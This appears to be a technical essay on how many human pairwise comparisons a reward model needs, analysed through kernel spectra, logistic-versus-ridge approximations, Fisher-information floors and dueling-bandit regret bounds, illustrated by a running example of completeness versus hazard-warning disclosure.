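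### Variation within a prompt

Take one prompt and draw two responses to it independently from the same model. The average of δδᵀ, the table of products of every two entries of δ, is the covariance matrix of the differences. Multiplying it out gives

E[δδᵀ | x] = 2E[φφᵀ | x] − 2m(x)m(x)ᵀ = 2 Cov(φ | x),

where m(x) is the average feature list for prompt x. The cross terms reduce to m(x)m(x)ᵀ because the two draws are independent. Averaging over prompts then gives twice the average within-prompt covariance, and the eigenvalues λ_i of this matrix take the place of the earlier ones. Each measures how much the responses to a single prompt differ along one direction.

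Variation between prompts cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If nine-tenths of the variance in completeness arises because some questions allow fuller answers than others, the difference in completeness between two responses has a variance of 0.2. It would be 2 if all the variation were within prompts. For simplicity, the running example assumes from here on that all variation is within prompts, so the difference variances are 2 for completeness and 0.0002 for hazard disclosure.

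Averaging over prompts can also make a direction look rarer than it is. If 1% of prompts concern dangerous products, and 1% of the responses to those prompts omit the warning, disclosure has a within-prompt variance of about 0.01 on those prompts and zero on the rest. The average over all prompts is about 0.0001, as in the example. Omissions are not especially rare on the prompts where they matter, but 99% of the labels go to prompts that don't concern dangerous products.

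Pásztor and colleagues showed that when a learner compares options from a single list, without prompts, the dueling kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice the original ones. This result requires patterns that average to zero, and a constant pattern disappears. Doubling the eigenvalues changes neither their order nor how fast they decay. Replacing the total covariance with the within-prompt covariance can change both, so a spectrum measured on unrelated responses may be misleading about comparisons.

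The two responses may also come from different models. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), one comes from a recent policy and the other from a fixed base policy. The covariance is then the sum of the two models' within-prompt covariances plus the outer product of their mean difference with itself. If one model always gives the warning and the other never does, this last term makes disclosure vary a great deal. But the term adds variation along only one direction per prompt, so if the model that omits the warning also writes shorter answers, the comparisons mostly reveal how people feel about the warning and the length together.

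### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the responses to one prompt are better overall than the responses to another. This is harmless for training a policy, because *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy and the same value of the objective. It matters to a developer who keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold, because that rule compares scores across prompts.

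*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can only identify directions that affect reward differences. Directions along which paired responses never differ are therefore a more serious gap. A ridge penalty gives such directions a weight of exactly zero, but a policy may later write responses that differ along them.

Comparisons also reveal rewards only relative to noise. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) write the probability of a choice as a function of the reward difference divided by a noise parameter, which they assume is known. Doubling both the reward difference and the noise parameter leaves every probability the same. Suppose people judge pairs that differ in safety with half as much noise as pairs that differ in style. A standard Bradley–Terry model would give safety twice the weight of style,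 even if people cared equally about both.

### Logistic fitting as ridge regression

Reward-model training minimises the logistic loss, and a ridge penalty adds ρ‖w‖² to it. Let t = w · δ be the predicted difference in reward, and let c be 1 if the person preferred y and −1 if they preferred y′. For small t, the loss on one comparison is

−log σ(ct) ≈ log 2 − ct/2 + t²/8 = (t − 2c)²/8 + constant.

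This is one eighth of the squared error with label 2c, which is 2 or −2, so the fit is approximately ridge regression with a penalty of 8ρ. If the true difference is t*, the label has mean about t* and variance about 4, so a comparison acts like a numerical measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 4.

With unlimited comparisons, the fitted weight on direction i is the true weight times

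λ_i/(λ_i + 8ρ).

For ρ = 0.01, this factor is 0.96 for completeness and 0.0025 for hazard disclosure, compared with 0.99 and 0.01 for numerical labels at the same ρ. The penalty is in effect four times as strong, because the logistic loss is an eighth as curved as squared error while the differences have twice the variance. Replacing ρ with 4ρ also works for the effective dimension, so for a power-law spectrum it still grows as ρ^(−1/α).

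Within this approximation, the learning curves from the previous section still apply, with the same exponent s/(1 + s). If rewards have variance V within a prompt, their differences have variance 2V, so the ratio of noise variance to target variance is 4/(2V) = 2/V. For V = 1 and s = 1, the error after 10,000 comparisons is about 0.028 of the variance of the differences. It was 0.020 with 10,000 numerical labels whose noise had the same variance as the target.

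The approximation gets worse as differences grow. At 1.4 points, a typical difference in the example, the exact loss for a correct prediction is 0.22 and the approximate loss is 0.24. At five points they are 0.007 and 1.3. The exact loss is almost flat there, so comparisons between very unequal responses barely influence the fit.

### A floor on the number of comparisons

Fisher information gives a limit that does not depend on how the learner fits its model, provided its estimates are unbiased. It measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in a parameter, and an unbiased estimate has a variance of at least one over the total information. For a choice with probability p = σ(w · δ), the information about weight w_i is

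(∂p/∂w_i)²/(p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)δ_i²,

because the slope of the logistic function is itself p(1 − p). This slope is at most 1/4, which it reaches when people are evenly split. A comparison therefore carries at most 1/4 of a unit of information about the reward difference and, on average, at most λ_i/4 about the weight on direction i. After n comparisons, the standard error of that weight is at least √(4/(nλ_i)).

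A standard error of 0.5 requires at least 16/λ_i comparisons, which is 8 for completeness and 80,000 for hazard disclosure. Both true weights are 1, so this is just about enough precision to tell that the weight is positive. The table applies the formula to preference sets of the sizes that Wang and colleagues used.

| Comparisons | Smallest standard error, completeness | Smallest standard error, hazard disclosure |
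|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.017 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 800,000 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |

If the variance of disclosure comes from one response in ten thousand omitting the warning, 80,000 comparisons contain about 16 omissions. Each provides at most 1/4 of a unit of information, so together they provide at most about 4 units, which is the amount needed for a standard error of 0.5. A ridge penalty can reduce the standard error below this minimum, but only by introducing bias. For example, a learner that always sets the weight on disclosure to zero has a standard error of zero, but its estimate is off by one point.

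The actual requirement is higher because many choices are fairly obvious: when one answer is much more complete than the other, people choose it whatever they think of its warning. If completeness is normally distributed and warnings differ only slightly in clarity, the slope averages 0.18 across pairs. This raises the 80,000 comparisons to about 110,000 and the 8 to about 20.

A comparison is nearly as informative as a numerical measurement when the true difference between two responses is small relative to the noise. If we could observe that difference plus logistic noise, the observation would carry 1/3 of a unit of information about the difference, whatever its size. A comparison between equally good responses carries 1/4 of a unit, which is three-quarters as much. This share falls to about a third when the responses differ by two points, and to 2% when they differ by five.

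### Comparisons between groups that rarely meet

Shah and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for the simpler problem in which each of m items has its own score. Here δ has a 1 for one of the compared items, a −1 for the other, and zeros elsewhere. The average of δδᵀ depends only on how often people compare each pair, and it has small eigenvalues when people seldom compare items in one group with items in another.

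They measured squared error both in the score differences between the items people compared and in the scores themselves. For the differences, the best possible error with m items and n comparisons is of order m/n, whatever the pattern of comparisons. For the scores, it depends heavily on the pattern. It is of order m²/n if all pairs appear equally often, but between order m³/n and order m⁴/n if the items form two equal groups linked by a single pair. With 100 items, the linked groups would therefore need at least 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, up to constants. Almost all of the difficulty is in placing one group relative to the other, and a test on more pairs from the same source would hardly detect an error in that placement.

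Pukdee and colleagues found a related limit when a learner trains on one distribution of pairs and predicts differences on another. Their upper bound divides the error on the training pairs by the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue (the smallest is always zero), which is a standard measure of how well connected the items are. In reward modelling, scoring each response separately would leave one disconnected group per prompt, and only shared features connect these groups.

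Shah and colleagues also analysed numerical judgements and found that, apart from constants, the error scales with the number of items and judgements as it does for comparisons. The choice between scores and comparisons then depends only on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is.

### When the learner chooses the pairs

Most theorems about kernels and comparisons concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one a person prefers, and tries to find the best option in the whole set. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one. Bounds on it depend on the information gain,

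Γ(T) = max ½ log det(I + K_T/τ),

where K_T holds the dueling kernel's values between T pairs, τ is a regularisation parameter, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the pairs. The logarithm of the determinant is a sum of log(1 + μ_i/τ) over the eigenvalues μ_i of K_T, so patterns with eigenvalues far below τ contribute almost nothing. With d features, Γ(T) grows as d log T. With exponential eigendecay it grows as a power of log T, and with λ_i = i^(−α) it grows roughly as T^(1/α). That is also how fast the effective dimension grows if ρ shrinks as 1/T.

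Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that a learner can keep its regret to order √(Γ(T)T), up to logarithms. Learners that receive numerical labels have the same guarantee, so comparisons are as good as numbers for finding the best option, up to constants and logarithms. Two earlier bounds were weaker. Pásztor and colleagues proved a bound of M²Γ(T)√T, where M is a factor discussed below, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, proved one of (Γ(T)T)^(3/4), the first of its kind for this problem. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, obtained Γ(T)√T + MΓ(T)³ for kernels as a special case of a more general result.

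For power-law spectra the differences are large. The last two columns give the average regret per query that each bound implies, ignoring logarithms.

| Result | Bound on total regret | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayal and colleagues | √(Γ(T)T) | T^(−0.25) | T^(−0.4) |
| Pásztor and colleagues | M²Γ(T)√T | no guarantee | M²T^(−0.3) |
| Xu and colleagues | (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) | no guarantee | T^(−0.1) |
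| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Γ(T)√T + MΓ(T)³ | no guarantee | T^(−0.3) + MT^(−0.4) |

"No guarantee" means that the bound on average regret does not shrink as T grows. Even under the best bound, halving the average regret takes many more queries when the eigenvalues fall slowly. It takes 16 times as many at α = 2 and about 6 times as many at α = 5.

All four are upper bounds, and it is less certain that they can't be improved. Kayal and colleagues' bound matches a lower bound that Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 for numerical labels with Gaussian noise. The Bradley–Terry model has a different noise distribution, so Kayal and colleagues present the match as an informal argument for tightness. The case is stronger for linear rewards, where Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the leading term of their bound is d√T for d features, which matches a lower bound for comparisons.

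*A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* reaches a similar conclusion for a different method, which draws a random reward function from those that fit the data and acts as if it were true. With comparisons, this method performs as well as the standard version does with numerical labels.

Kayal and colleagues tested their method on real users' ratings of 275 restaurants, which they treated as the true rewards. The features were 32 numbers per restaurant, which a language model had computed from its reviews. Their method had consistently lower regret than Pásztor and colleagues' method. However, they simulated the comparisons from the ratings, and 275 options are far fewer than the responses a language model could write.

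### Obvious choices and the curvature factor

The factor M in these bounds is the largest possible reciprocal of the logistic function's slope. The reciprocal is 4 for evenly matched options. If utilities range from −5 to 5, they can differ by as much as 10, and M exceeds 22,000. Pásztor and colleagues' bound contains M², which is nearly 500 million.

Kayal and colleagues removed M by controlling which pairs the learner asks about. In each round, their method repeatedly queries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain according to the kernel, without using the answers so far. At the end of the round, it fits the reward and discards every option that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining options have increasingly similar rewards, so later comparisons are close and informative, and the analysis can replace M by 6 from the second round on. The first round can still include lopsided pairs,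 and the theorem applies only beyond some minimum number of queries.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead use a version of the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for each query, some reward function nearly fits all the earlier ones but is far off on the new one. They weight the error on the new query by the slope of the logistic function there, so mistakes about the size of an obvious preference get little weight. For kernels, this dimension is at most of the order of the information gain.

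In their bound, M appears only in a term that grows more slowly with T, if the eigenvalues fall fast enough (for power laws, α must exceed 4). That term can still be very large. For a linear reward, the bound is roughly 2d√T + Md³, and with d = 10 and M = 22,000 the second term is larger until about a trillion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is probably very loose. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 queries, their method beat the older ones and did about as well as Kayal and colleagues' method.

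A developer with a fixed set of comparisons cannot choose closer pairs, but M is too pessimistic here too, because it describes the most lopsided pair while the Fisher information depends on the average slope. Suppose reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, which is a very wide spread. For a small feature independent of the rest of the reward, the average slope is then about 0.075, so the relevant factor is about 13 rather than 22,000.

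### Fixed data and sequences of decisions

Guarantees for fixed data need some assumption about what the data cover. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied learning from records of a person making a series of choices. At each step the person picks from a finite list of actions, with probabilities that follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, so the data are not pairwise comparisons. The method estimates the reward behind the choices and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted value of each action. It therefore avoids actions that the data cover poorly, and the data only have to cover what the best policy would do.

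They proved bounds for three kinds of spectrum. With finitely many non-zero eigenvalues or exponential decay, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, if the data cover that policy well. With power-law decay, the rate also depends on the number of input dimensions. For ten dimensions and bounded eigenfunctions, the rate is only about n^(−0.11) at α = 10, and the bound gives no guarantee at α = 5. Their bounds also contain a factor of e^H, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. Like M, this factor comes from the flattening of the choice probabilities.

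Pavlovic and colleagues studied a learner that acts over many steps in an unknown environment and gets one comparison per episode. Their bound on average regret after N episodes falls as N^(−(α − 1)²/(2α(α + 1))). At α = 2 this is N^(−0.08), so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many episodes. At α = 5 it is N^(−0.27), and halving the bound takes about 13 times as many. Some of these episodes are needed to learn how the environment responds, which is unnecessary when a language model writes a single response. This too is an upper bound, so the learner may need far fewer episodes.

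### Assumptions about the reward

All of these kernel guarantees assume that the reward has a bounded norm, and this already limits how much people can care about low-eigenvalue patterns. If v_i² is the reward's power on pattern i, then

‖r‖² = Σ v_i²/λ_i,

with the original kernel's eigenvalues. In the running example completeness and hazard disclosure each contribute 1 to this sum, although disclosure accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. A reward with a hundred such features, all as important to people as completeness, would have a squared norm of about 100 and still look almost perfectly simple by its target power. The bounds would hold, but with larger constants.

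For power-law spectra, a finite norm requires the power beyond pattern k to fall at least as fast as k^(−α), so s must be at least α, which is above 1 for these kernels. Cui and colleagues estimated s at between 0.25 and 0.36 on images and superconductors. Targets like these have an infinite norm, and if human preferences resemble them, none of the regret bounds for power-law kernels applies.

The theorems also assume that the learner knows the kernel. Kayal and colleagues' method, for example, uses it to decide which pairs are uncertain and which options to discard. A reward model whose features change during training has no fixed kernel.

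## Which kernel a reward model has, and why complexity depends on it

Changing the kernel can change a target's spectral complexity even when the target stays the same. In the running example, the kernel z1z1′ + z2z2′ gives completeness an eigenvalue of 1 and hazard disclosure an eigenvalue of 0.0001. If a model stores completeness on a scale a thousand times smaller, the kernel becomes 0.000001z1z1′ + z2z2′, while the reward r = z1 + z2 and the sampled responses stay the same. Disclosure keeps its eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue of completeness falls to 0.000001, so 99.99% of the reward's power now lies on the pattern the learner picks up last. With unlimited labels and ρ = 0.0001, ridge regression recovers half of the weight on disclosure and 1% of the weight on completeness.

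The spectral complexity of human values is therefore defined only relative to a kernel and a distribution of responses. This makes it quite different from description length, which is what people often mean when they call human values complex.

### Spectral complexity and description length

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Parity has a very short description, since a program only has to count the ones and check whether the count is odd. Yet the bound that Simon and colleagues derived implies that its spectral complexity is very high for common kernels.

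Parity is hard for these kernels because flipping any bit changes the answer, while the kernels treat strings that differ in one bit as very similar. In *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021) trained a network with four hidden layers and a standard activation function on half of the 2,048 strings of 11 bits. On the other half it was right only 29% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it tended to predict the same parity for neighbouring strings.

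They then looked for a kernel better suited to the problem and found one that treats neighbouring strings as almost unrelated and strings with every bit flipped as opposites, which is correct for parity when the number of bits is odd. This kernel should get about 75% of the test strings right, because it should get all those whose opposites are in the training set and half of the rest by luck. Two networks with this kernel, differing only in its overall scale, reached 82% and 100%. The kernel cannot explain the perfect score, and they leave it unexplained.

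Someone who already knew the rule could choose an even better kernel. Let χ(a) be 1 if string a has an odd number of ones and −1 otherwise, and use the kernel K(a, b) = χ(a)χ(b). Parity is then the only pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, so a model with this kernel can learn parity from one noiseless label but can't learn anything else.

Description length does predict how many labels a learner needs if it checks every short program against them. Suppose the answer is the parity of 3 particular bits out of 100. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) proves that regression with the tangent kernel needs on the order of d^k labels for k bits out of d, which is on the order of a million here. But there are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits, and a noiseless label on a random string rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a learner that checked every choice would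 need only about 20 labels. Checking all short programs this way would take far too much computation in practice.

Conversely, a function with a long description can be easy to learn. Take the spectrum λ_i = 1/i² and a target made of the first 20 patterns, with random coefficients of similar size written to ten digits each. Any program for this target must contain about 200 random digits. With 100 noiseless labels and no ridge penalty, the average-case formula from earlier gives an error of about 0.4% of the variance. Adding a million more random coefficients that together carry 0.01% of the variance would lengthen the program by ten million digits but raise the error by only about 0.02 percentage points.

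### Complexity of value

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex is about description length. *Complexity of value*, a page on the Alignment Forum, states it for an AI that must be complete when its designers finish it, without large amounts of further human advice. The preferences of such an AI would have to contain a large amount of data, and any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong. The thesis excludes only "non-meta" simple solutions, so it still allows a short instruction to learn what people want.

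So even if the thesis is true, human values could be easy to learn from comparisons, as the random target with 20 patterns was. And if human values include short rules that resemble parity, they could be hard to learn even though the thesis is false.

Description length sets one limit on reward learning. A comparison gives at most one bit, so 7,000 comparisons give at most 7,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. If human values contained a megabyte of detail that a model did not already have, no method could recover all of it from so few comparisons, though a method might still recover enough to predict most choices.

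Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues that a preference for simple explanations could not identify what people value. A person's behaviour depends on a reward and on a planner, a procedure that turns the reward into choices, and many different pairs lead to the same behaviour. The person could be perfectly rational, with a reward that makes every action they take optimal, or perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite reward. They could also have a constant reward and a planner that ignores it. Armstrong proves that these absurd pairs are at most a constant more complex than the sensible one. Rohin Shah, who introduces the post, finds the proof suggestive but points out that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other kinds of regularisation.

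The problem remains with the ridge penalty. If we reverse every reward and assume that people tend to choose the worse response, all the choice probabilities stay the same, and r and −r have the same norm. A reward of zero has an even smaller norm, and it also fits if the planner accounts for every choice.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance, assuming that people tend to choose the response they value more. This seems roughly right for many comparisons, but any systematic mistake people make becomes part of the learned reward. If people choose the more confident of two answers because they can't check the facts, the model will learn to reward confidence, and a kernel that suits the data better will only help it learn this from fewer comparisons.

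One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that there are plenty of natural assumptions to choose from. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions rule out many absurd rewards, but he did not agree that they are enough to arrive at a reasonable one.

### A linear head on frozen features

When developers train only the reward head, the kernel is the linear kernel on the model's internal states, which come entirely from earlier training. A distinction that people care about has a large eigenvalue if the internal states vary a lot along that distinction across responses to the same prompt.

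Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied learners with fixed kernels of this sort, though not on language-model responses. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, fairness and honesty, with 20 people per value. Another 200 rated how similar the actions were. Wynn and colleagues also collected similarity scores from 20 language and embedding models and used each model's scores as a kernel.

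A kernel regression learner then trained for 1,000 rounds on 25 of the 50 actions. In each round, it chose from a random set of ten and received the chosen action's average human rating plus a little noise. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further training.

Kernels that agreed more closely with the human similarity ratings usually led to better choices. For morality, the rank correlation between this agreement and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on unseen actions. On unseen actions, the correlation was positive for nine of the ten values. The exception was the difficulty of an action (−0.24), and Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. As their theory predicted, agreement about the similarity between seen and unseen actions mattered most. When agreement was measured on those pairs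 alone, the correlation for morality was 0.77.

A control experiment replaced the human ratings with each description's character count, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and used a second kernel built from the same counts. The table gives the average score of the chosen actions.

| Kernel | Morality, learning | Morality, unseen actions | Character count, learning | Character count, unseen actions |
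|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings | 80.0 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Character counts | 44.1 | 51.6 | 80.4 | 44.3 |

During learning, each kernel did better on the reward that suited it. On unseen actions, the human kernel did slightly better even at predicting character counts. Wynn and colleagues attributed this to the other kernel's sensitivity to how they had split the actions.

The learning phase is a weak test of label efficiency, since 1,000 rounds provide an average of 40 labels for each of 25 actions, with noise of about one point on a 100-point scale. The unseen actions are a better test because the learner has to extrapolate from 25 examples. Even there, the models with more human-like similarity scores might have done better because they were better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues partly ruled this out by gradually blending each model's scores with the human ones,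 which improved the results for every model. The experiment supports the idea that some kernels suit human values better than others, but it can't confirm a rate because they didn't measure eigenvalues or vary the number of labels.

### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

The tangent kernel applies if developers also train the backbone but its weights barely move. Malladi and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning behaved like regression with this kernel, and also ran the regression itself using a model with 125 million parameters. The regression's accuracy was comparable to that of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks.

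The gaps on the harder tasks matter for reward models, which usually have far more labels than these experiments used. With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 89.2% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel reached 65.5%, against 77.3% for fine-tuning. That gap grew from 8 points with 16 examples per class to 12 with 64, so fine-tuning made better use of the extra labels on this task.

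The kernel also did much better when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, such as by adding "It was" after a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". With a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was only 3 points on tasks where it reached 16 points without one. The gap was this large even though Malladi and colleagues fitted the unprompted model's new head before fine-tuning the rest. A reward model that prompts the language model to judge whether a response is good, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, would come closer to the conditions of their theorem than one with a new head.

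Many developers save memory by training only low-rank additions to the weights, a method called LoRA. Malladi and colleagues proved that this leaves the tangent kernel almost unchanged if the rank is high enough, so the kernel view then applies to LoRA wherever it applies to ordinary fine-tuning.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues asked whether the tangent kernel's spectrum can predict how well fine-tuning will go. They computed the kernel on 32 training texts before fine-tuning and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. When they trained the same two layers on each of four tasks, a higher ratio always went with a higher final loss. The ratio was less useful for choosing which layers to train. On one set of film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,900 across four choices of layers, while accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%.

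Such a ratio cannot measure a task's difficulty in general, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Relabelling the same film reviews by whether they contain an odd number of words would not change the ratio.

For larger models, the best evidence so far is indirect. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found that the average weight change stayed below 0.011 in every part of the model. They take this as support for using the tangent kernel, although they describe their theory as a design guide, not an exact account of training. But small changes can add up across billions of weights. In the experiments by Malladi and colleagues, the kernel changed little on almost every task by their criterion, yet the linear approximation still failed on several.

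The theory suggests that, in models where each token can draw only on the tokens before it, later tokens provide at least as rich a training signal as earlier ones, if the internal states at neighbouring tokens are related in a certain way. Kowsher and Chen therefore trained through only the last few hundred tokens, which matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all their tests. If the same holds for reward models, the final token is a sensible place to read off the score.

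Kowsher and Chen also report the effective rank of the tangent kernel, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one. It was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every token position they tested, in models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning could still learn many more than five patterns, because the tail of small eigenvalues adds little to the effective rank. For example, the spectrum λ_i = 1/i² has an effective rank of 1.6 but an effective dimension of 157 at ρ = 0.0001. Part of the largest eigenvalue may also reflect features that all the texts share, which cancel out when texts are compared.

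### Training that changes the features

Training can change a kernel in two ways, which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls rescaling and adaptation. Rescaling multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor. This has the same effect as weakening the ridge penalty, so the model still learns patterns in the same order. Adaptation raises some eigenvalues relative to others and can change the patterns themselves. After adaptation, the original kernel's exponents α and s no longer determine the learning rate as Caponnetto and De Vito's theorem describes.

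Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens in a simplified network that trains on a steady stream of fresh examples. The result depends on β = s/α. If β is above 1, the target has a finite norm under the original kernel, and the error falls with training time t as t^(−β) whether or not the features adapt. If β is below 1, the norm is infinite and adaptation helps:

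fixed features: t^(−β); adapting features: t^(−2β/(1 + β)).

For very small β, this nearly doubles the exponent. The superconductor data that Cui and colleagues analysed have s = 0.25 and α = 2.7, so β is about 0.09. Halving the error would take about 1,800 times as much training with fixed features, but about 60 times as much with adapting ones. Bordelon and colleagues note that values of β below 1 are typical of real data, and they saw the predicted improvement in networks trained on image tasks.

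However, this result is about training time and doesn't show that the number of human labels needed falls as much. In the model behind this result, training changes only how strongly each feature counts, so the network can't learn a feature that it lacked at the start.

Theory predicts the number of labels needed only for networks much simpler than a reward model. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) derives exponents for how error falls with more data in two kinds of small network. It finds several regimes, which depend on the number of examples and how strongly training penalises large weights. The error can level off between regimes, so a slope measured over one range of data may not continue into the next. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses rougher scaling arguments to predict how many examples a network needs, and tests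 them on networks with two or three layers and on single attention heads, a component of language models.

Parity shows more clearly what adapting features can do. If the answer depends on k of d bits, a small network can learn to use only those bits. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* cites results that such a network needs a number of examples polynomial in d, times a factor exponential in k. The exponent on d is therefore fixed, whereas for the tangent kernel it grows with k. The saving could be small or absent for 3 bits out of 100, but for 10 bits the kernel needs an impractically large number of examples.

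Gradient descent can find the relevant bits only if the examples contain some sign of which ones they are. The parity of all the bits in a random string gives no such sign, because someone who knows every bit but one can still only guess the answer, so a partial solution gives no hint of the full one. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a slightly randomised form of gradient descent fails to train networks with one hidden layer on any given parity above a certain size. Earlier bounds had shown only that some parity must be hard for each algorithm. The input distribution also matters. According to *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), there are distributions on which gradient descent learns parities of a few bits, although no linear model of reasonable size can approximate the whole family.

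This suggests that adaptation would help a reward model most with distinctions that already affect many labels. It would do little for hazard disclosure if only one or two of the 14,000 responses in a preference set leave out the warning. Adaptation can also happen late in training, which is one possible reason for the sudden drop in loss that Wang and colleagues saw in WorldPM.

### What pretraining can move into the kernel

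Pretraining exposes a model to far more text than any set of comparisons does, including much about dangerous chemicals and about what people think of those who fail to warn others. It can therefore produce features that would take far too many comparisons to learn. The kernel then already captures some of the complexity of human values, so the reward model has less to learn from the labels.

How much this reduces the number of comparisons needed depends on how pretraining changes the features. Suppose pretraining only stores disclosure on a scale 100 times larger. The eigenvalue rises to 1, and the ridge penalty no longer suppresses disclosure. But people's choices still depend on the same tiny differences in reward, so estimating the value of a warning to within half a point still takes at least 80,000 comparisons.

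Sharing a feature across topics reduces the number of comparisons much more. Suppose the model uses the same feature to represent a missing warning about toxic gas, drug doses or live wires, and this feature has a within-prompt variance of 0.01. The minimum then falls from 80,000 comparisons to 800, because the model also learns about gas warnings from labels about drug doses. This reduction holds only if people care about these omissions equally. If they mind the missing gas warning much more, the difference has its own pattern with a very small eigenvalue, and the model will at first underestimate how much they mind.

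Language models do seem to already have much of this knowledge. Wynn and colleagues also gave their task to nine chat models as text, and most chose less than one immoral action on average. But chat models have usually already been trained on human preferences, so that earlier feedback may partly explain the result.

Pretraining cannot determine what a particular group of people wants. Reward models for two groups that disagree about whether blunt answers are better than tactful ones can have the same features and the same kernel, and only the groups' comparisons will reveal the disagreement. Simon and colleagues proved a conservation law which implies that a kernel that makes widely shared values easier to learn must make some other functions harder to learn. If pretraining makes the values expressed in most text easier to learn, the values that become harder to learn may include those of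 people who write little text, however strongly they hold them.

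## What spectrum human preferences plausibly have

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on how much of people's preferences lies outside its kernel's leading patterns. Direct measurements of this are scarce, and researchers sometimes mean different things when they call human preferences "low-dimensional". We therefore start with some candidate spectra and what each would imply.

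### Four candidate spectra

The most optimistic assumption is that preferences have only a few dimensions, say ten. A weaker assumption is exponential decay, where the power beyond pattern k shrinks by a constant factor with each further pattern. Under a power law, this power shrinks much more slowly, as k^(−s). A few strong directions may also account for nearly all of the variance in reward, while people still care about some weak directions, such as hazard disclosure, along which the sampled responses hardly differ.

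The table shows roughly how many comparisons a learner needs under these assumptions to bring its error down to 10% and to 1% of the reward variance within a prompt, if it always fits the best number of patterns. The numbers come from the earlier approximation for comparisons. If the variance is 1, a learner that fits the first k patterns to n comparisons has an error of about the missed power plus 2k/n.

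| Assumption | Comparisons for 10% error | Comparisons for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten directions hold all the power | 200 | 2,000 |
| Exponential decay, with e^(−k/10) of the power beyond pattern k | 980 | 15,000 |
| Power law with s = 1 | 800 | 80,000 |
| Power law with s = 0.25 | 2.4 million | 240 billion |
| Ten strong directions, and ten weak ones with 0.01% of the power each | 200 | 2,200 |

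The ten weak directions together hold only 0.1% of the power, so they barely change the totals. But each is like hazard disclosure, whose weight takes at least 80,000 comparisons to estimate to within half a point.

A learning curve could distinguish some of these assumptions. On logarithmic axes, the error falls with a slope of about −1 if there are ten directions or if the decay is exponential. Under a power law, the slope is −0.5 at s = 1 and −0.2 at s = 0.25. But the curves with and without weak directions nearly coincide until the error is close to 0.1%, so a good learning curve is no evidence that weak directions don't exist. To find a weak direction, researchers would have to guess what it is, write pairs of responses that differ in little else, and ask people to choose. In the running example, people would prefer the answer with the toxic-gas warning 73% of the time, and a hundred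 comparisons would be enough to show this preference.

### Variation over responses and variation between people

Suppose person u's reward is a weighted sum of features, r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y). The spectrum discussed so far comes from the covariance of the features φ over responses to the same prompt. The covariance of the weights w_u over people also has a spectrum, and its largest eigenvalues correspond to the main ways people's tastes differ.

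Either spectrum can be simple while the other is complex. If everyone gives a weight of 1 to each of the same thousand features, people don't differ, yet learning the reward they share could take many comparisons. If instead each of a thousand people cares about exactly one feature, and no two care about the same one, every individual's reward is very simple, but their weights vary along 999 directions.

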